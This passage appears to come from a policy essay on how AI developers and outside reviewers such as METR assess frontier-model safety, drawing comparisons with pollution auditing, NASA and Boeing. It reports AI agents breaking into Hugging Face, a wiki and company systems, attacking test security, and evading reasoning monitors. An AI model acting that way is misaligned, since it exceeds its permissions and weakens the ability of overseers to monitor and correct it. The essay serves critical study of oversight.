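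The evidence that Astra would behave well is less solid. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests in its notice, so outsiders can't work out how high Astra's true rate might be.

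The company had also designed the test around a failure it was working hard to remove. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction was honest, but it would have been more useful before the launch.

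### The argument over the release

OpenAI's case is that it found a danger early, disclosed it, accepted a delay and released the model only with much stronger protection. OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that its ordinary product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in a research environment where the company had switched some of them off. Astra has more protection than those ordinary safeguards provide. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, and that a Critical rating does not mean the model can break into any system a user chooses.

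OpenAI adds that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do. This is a real benefit and a reason not to delay indefinitely, but it is less clearly a reason to release the model to everyone in early September. OpenAI is giving the most useful defensive abilities to a small group first, and it could have served that group while it kept testing the general version.

In August Forlini wrote that it was difficult to judge whether the new security measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full account of the break-in. The technical report supplied much of that account a week later, though Forlini noted that it still left out the instructions researchers had given the agents.

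The most serious objection comes from OpenAI's own evidence. The safeguards must cover two dangers, one of which is harmful action by the model itself. OpenAI guards against this partly by monitoring the reasoning that Astra writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, discloses that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI replies that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both points are fair, but because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, OpenAI has to rely more on tests of its behaviour, and the evidence from those tests was already thin.

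Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the essay's reasoning circular, because Pachocki also argues that the strongest reason to build much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous ones. The two positions are compatible if the slowdown is modest and the defensive work comes first. But an argument that supports both speed and delay offers little guidance for a particular decision, and someone under pressure can use whichever half suits them.

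Kahn also reports that, in the week of the launch, evidence emerged that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed this incident. That makes it riskier to assume that the public sequence of warnings is complete, though it doesn't make the Hugging Face report false.

The dispute over the halt may become a legal one. Fortune (2026) reported in February that California law now makes a developer's published safety commitments binding. It was covering an accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its framework with an earlier model. A regulator testing the Astra decision would have to decide whether "cannot rule out" was enough to require a halt, and what counts as having specified a standard.

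OpenAI may change the rule. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. The notice that declared Astra Critical two weeks later did not announce a finished version. OpenAI has good reasons to revise the rule, which gives so little detail about the most dangerous models. If the new version replaces the halt with a partial pause like the one OpenAI used for Astra, the company should say so and explain why the stricter rule would have been wrong in August.

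## Check who else reads the evidence: outside reviewers and staff who disagree

Several outside groups tested parts of Astra, but none publicly judged whether its safeguards were good enough for release. Asking outsiders to make that judgement is an obvious remedy for a biased reading, though outsiders can be biased too, especially if the company chooses and pays them. The best test of having someone else choose and pay the reviewers comes from factories in western India.

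### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory picked its auditor, paid the fee and sent the report to the state regulator, which could order the factory to close. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested new auditing rules on 233 factories for two years and compared them with 240 factories that stayed under the old rules.

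Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a step the researchers called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot. The true share was 59 per cent, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The factories also reduced their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the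 largest cuts at the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Back-checks were probably important. If engineers re-measure one reading in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked. But a back-check works best when there is a right answer to compare with, as when honest engineers measure the same chimney and get similar readings. Honest readers of a safety report may disagree about what the same test result means.

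### What changed after *Columbia* and the 737 MAX

The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up, but soon shared the role among engineers and safety staff at its centres. If they disagreed with a project manager, they could appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

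In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety formally opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might still break off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and decided to launch, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The crew returned safely, but that shows very little about who was right. In 1986 the launch director never learned of the engineers' objections. By 2006 the reform had made such objections harder to miss, and they reached the administrator and the public before the launch, though he could overrule them as easily as before.

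In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its crew, although Boeing thought the capsule was safe enough to carry them. That decision suggests that caution could prevail, but NASA's investigation of the mission, released in February 2026, criticised the agency's leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware.

Congress addressed the 737 MAX's problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA now approves the individual employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and the act makes it illegal to interfere with them. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of critical systems.

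An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these employees' reporting lines, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the certifier had found it did not meet the standards. The pressure therefore continued after the reform. The regulator found out and had a rule to enforce, but the proposed fines equal less than half an hour of Boeing's revenue.

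### What METR thought of Anthropic's evidence

METR has come closest to being an outside auditor in AI. It began with a pilot in 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them.

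METR examined whether the August Risk Report justified Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

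These findings are compatible because Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly on the ground that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic had relied on all three, claiming, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage.

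METR's agreement therefore goes out of date quickly. A model's lack of ability is a good reason to believe it is safe, but developers are always working to make their models more capable. The review came out on 20 October, about three months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later. An outsider who remembers only that METR agreed with "low" might apply that rating to a later model for which the main reason no longer holds.

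Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing how a model escaped notice could help someone else evade monitoring. But withholding them gave the public too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

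In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) found a similar difference between the public and private versions of the report's section on automated research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

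A single estimate just below two is not a sign of fraud, unlike the cluster of readings just below the limit in Gujarat. Two cases in which the private evidence was more worrying than the public version are also too few to show a pattern. If omissions were equally likely to make the company look better or worse, two in a row would make it look better a quarter of the time. But the two cases do show why a reviewer has to compare the private and public versions.

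Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published. But even an unused veto can matter, because reviewers know that a harsher draft might never appear.

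### More access, less to publish

METR got much more access for its next assessment. According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It also provided company hardware and workspace, and waived any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

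METR concluded from this work that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

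Competition directly limited who could see the evidence. Anthropic's reason for redacting it is fair, even on safety grounds, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second and third reader are most useful for this kind of evidence, and only METR and Anthropic could read it.

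The contrast with METR's earlier work suggests that access and openness can conflict. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies withheld nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. The October review also came out without redactions, but its reviewers had seen only one document, and a company has less reason to censor reviewers who have seen little.

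Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the evidence itself should be public. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but a reviewer of a safety report mostly has to use judgement. If that judgement is private, other researchers can't learn from it or correct it, and a proper standard may never develop. This is a strong argument for publishing test results, transcripts and the reasoning that connects them to a risk rating, but a weaker one for publishing methods that would help a rival train a better model.

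Outside review can help even before the reviewer reads anything. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. People seem to look harder when they know in advance that somebody will check, as in Kunda's account of accountability.

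### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Anthropic says in its policy that it is working towards regular, comprehensive outside review. So far, the policy requires outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when a "significantly redacted" Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reasonable outside researcher could not tell from the public version whether to agree with the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this test.

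The threshold is a weak point because Anthropic decides whether it has been crossed. If Anthropic reads the evidence generously and concludes that it hasn't, nothing automatically requires Anthropic to have that reading checked. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but Anthropic believed they had not. Anthropic gave METR access anyway, and the trust could have requested a review, so this weakness did no obvious harm this time.

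Anthropic selects the reviewer after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and with the ways tests can mislead. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also must not have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at the company.

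Anthropic must send every section of the report to at least one outside reviewer, and may redact only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, so each may see only part of the report. Reviewers assess the reasoning, note any disagreements and judge whether the public redactions were justified. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. These terms are better than those of the October review, in which Anthropic had a veto. But "confidential" is a broad term, and 30 days is a short time to comment on a report whose contents Anthropic has known for months.

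The rules on relationships leave out friendship and shared workplaces, which matter in a field this small. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators, also work inside the companies they oversee, but a bank cannot remove them.

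METR disclosed its ties, criticised Anthropic's evidence and publicised the redactions, which counts against the suggestion that it simply approves what Anthropic tells it. But Gyges is right that METR can't make the company do anything. It can embarrass Anthropic, which may be enough while Anthropic wants a reputation for safety.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on what employees tell them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not disclose what the information was.

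The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

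OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which is probably the most useful view. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required. An outsider can't say whether OpenAI was justified without knowing what they shared and what they had permission to share.

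The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who was right. The three wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An OpenAI employee who is unsure whether to mention an awkward result to METR now knows that a colleague lost a job after talking to METR. That employee doesn't know what the colleague was allowed to say, so saying nothing is the safe choice.

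Suppose three employees know about a problem, and each has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator will hear about it 88 per cent of the time. If fear lowers each person's chance to 25 per cent, the evaluator will hear about it only 58 per cent of the time. The evaluator may not notice the change and may take the silence as reassurance. Such silence would have mattered in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI asked METR to study only one week in July and the most revealing decisions came earlier.

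To protect its secrets without creating this uncertainty, a company could give staff a written list of what they may not tell an evaluator, let them share everything else, and bind the evaluator to confidentiality. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing such a list, even if it never explains the dismissals.

Anthropic's policy gives dissenters some protection. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so more people can object. However, the reporting process is for breaches, so it doesn't cover an engineer who thinks colleagues have read an ambiguous result too generously, and the policy doesn't require anyone to answer that engineer.

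Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring companies to record safety objections, reply to them in writing and send them up a reporting chain separate from the managers under pressure to ship. NASA did something similar in 2006. Outside reviewers could also ask to see the recorded objections and replies.

### Who chooses, pays, opens the door and publishes

The table compares the Gujarat experiment with METR's recent work at Anthropic and with the government evaluators that one draft bill in Congress would create.

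| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The factory | Random assignment | Anthropic, with the trust's approval for a formal review | The government |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Not Anthropic, though it supplied free use of its models | The government, unless it charges the companies |
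| Who controls access | The factory, under a duty to have an audit | The regulator | Anthropic | The law |
| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after redactions | The government; publication would depend on the final rules |

On pay, METR is in a much better position than Gujarat's old auditors, and it has one advantage over the new ones because it reports to the public. In how it is chosen and given access, it is closer to the old auditors. METR knows that Anthropic can invite someone else next time, even if it has never softened a finding because of that. There are also too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to work well yet. If three organisations can do the job and two of them have staff who live with Anthropic employees, only one is eligible.

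The companies could already adopt back-checking. Suppose a safety report contains 40 test results, four of which have serious mistakes. If an outsider picks eight at random and reruns those tests, there is a 61 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one of the four. The company wouldn't know in advance which eight would be picked, so it couldn't take extra care with only those. This would catch bad measurements and badly run tests, but it wouldn't settle how to interpret a correct result.

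Barkett and colleagues go further and call for evaluators who are not funded by developers, do not need a developer's cooperation for access and can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. However, the board mostly investigates after an accident, and an AI evaluator would need the same independence before a release.

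Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. METR lacks the power to block, and that power made honest audits matter to the factories in Gujarat. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put the burden of proof on them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less to judge a model against.

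The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer could not choose its evaluators or send them away. Even if company fees funded the regulator, no evaluator would have to please a particular company to get paid, much as with Gujarat's central pool. Under the other two bills, the evaluators' independence would depend on whether the regulator ran the evaluations itself or let developers hire someone.

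Government evaluators could still grow too close to the companies. Barkett and colleagues note that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the expertise is concentrated at the developers. The FAA delegated so much to Boeing partly because it lacked the staff and knowledge to do the work itself. An AI regulator that can't match the developers' salaries may end up relying on the developers' engineers to interpret results.

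Having a government evaluator doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what it finds, either. The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes, but the public learned this only a year later, when the House committee released the estimate. A bill could prevent such delays by requiring the regulator to publish each evaluation before or soon after the model's release, with a list of what it left out and why. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic would release about eight more models in that time at its recent pace.
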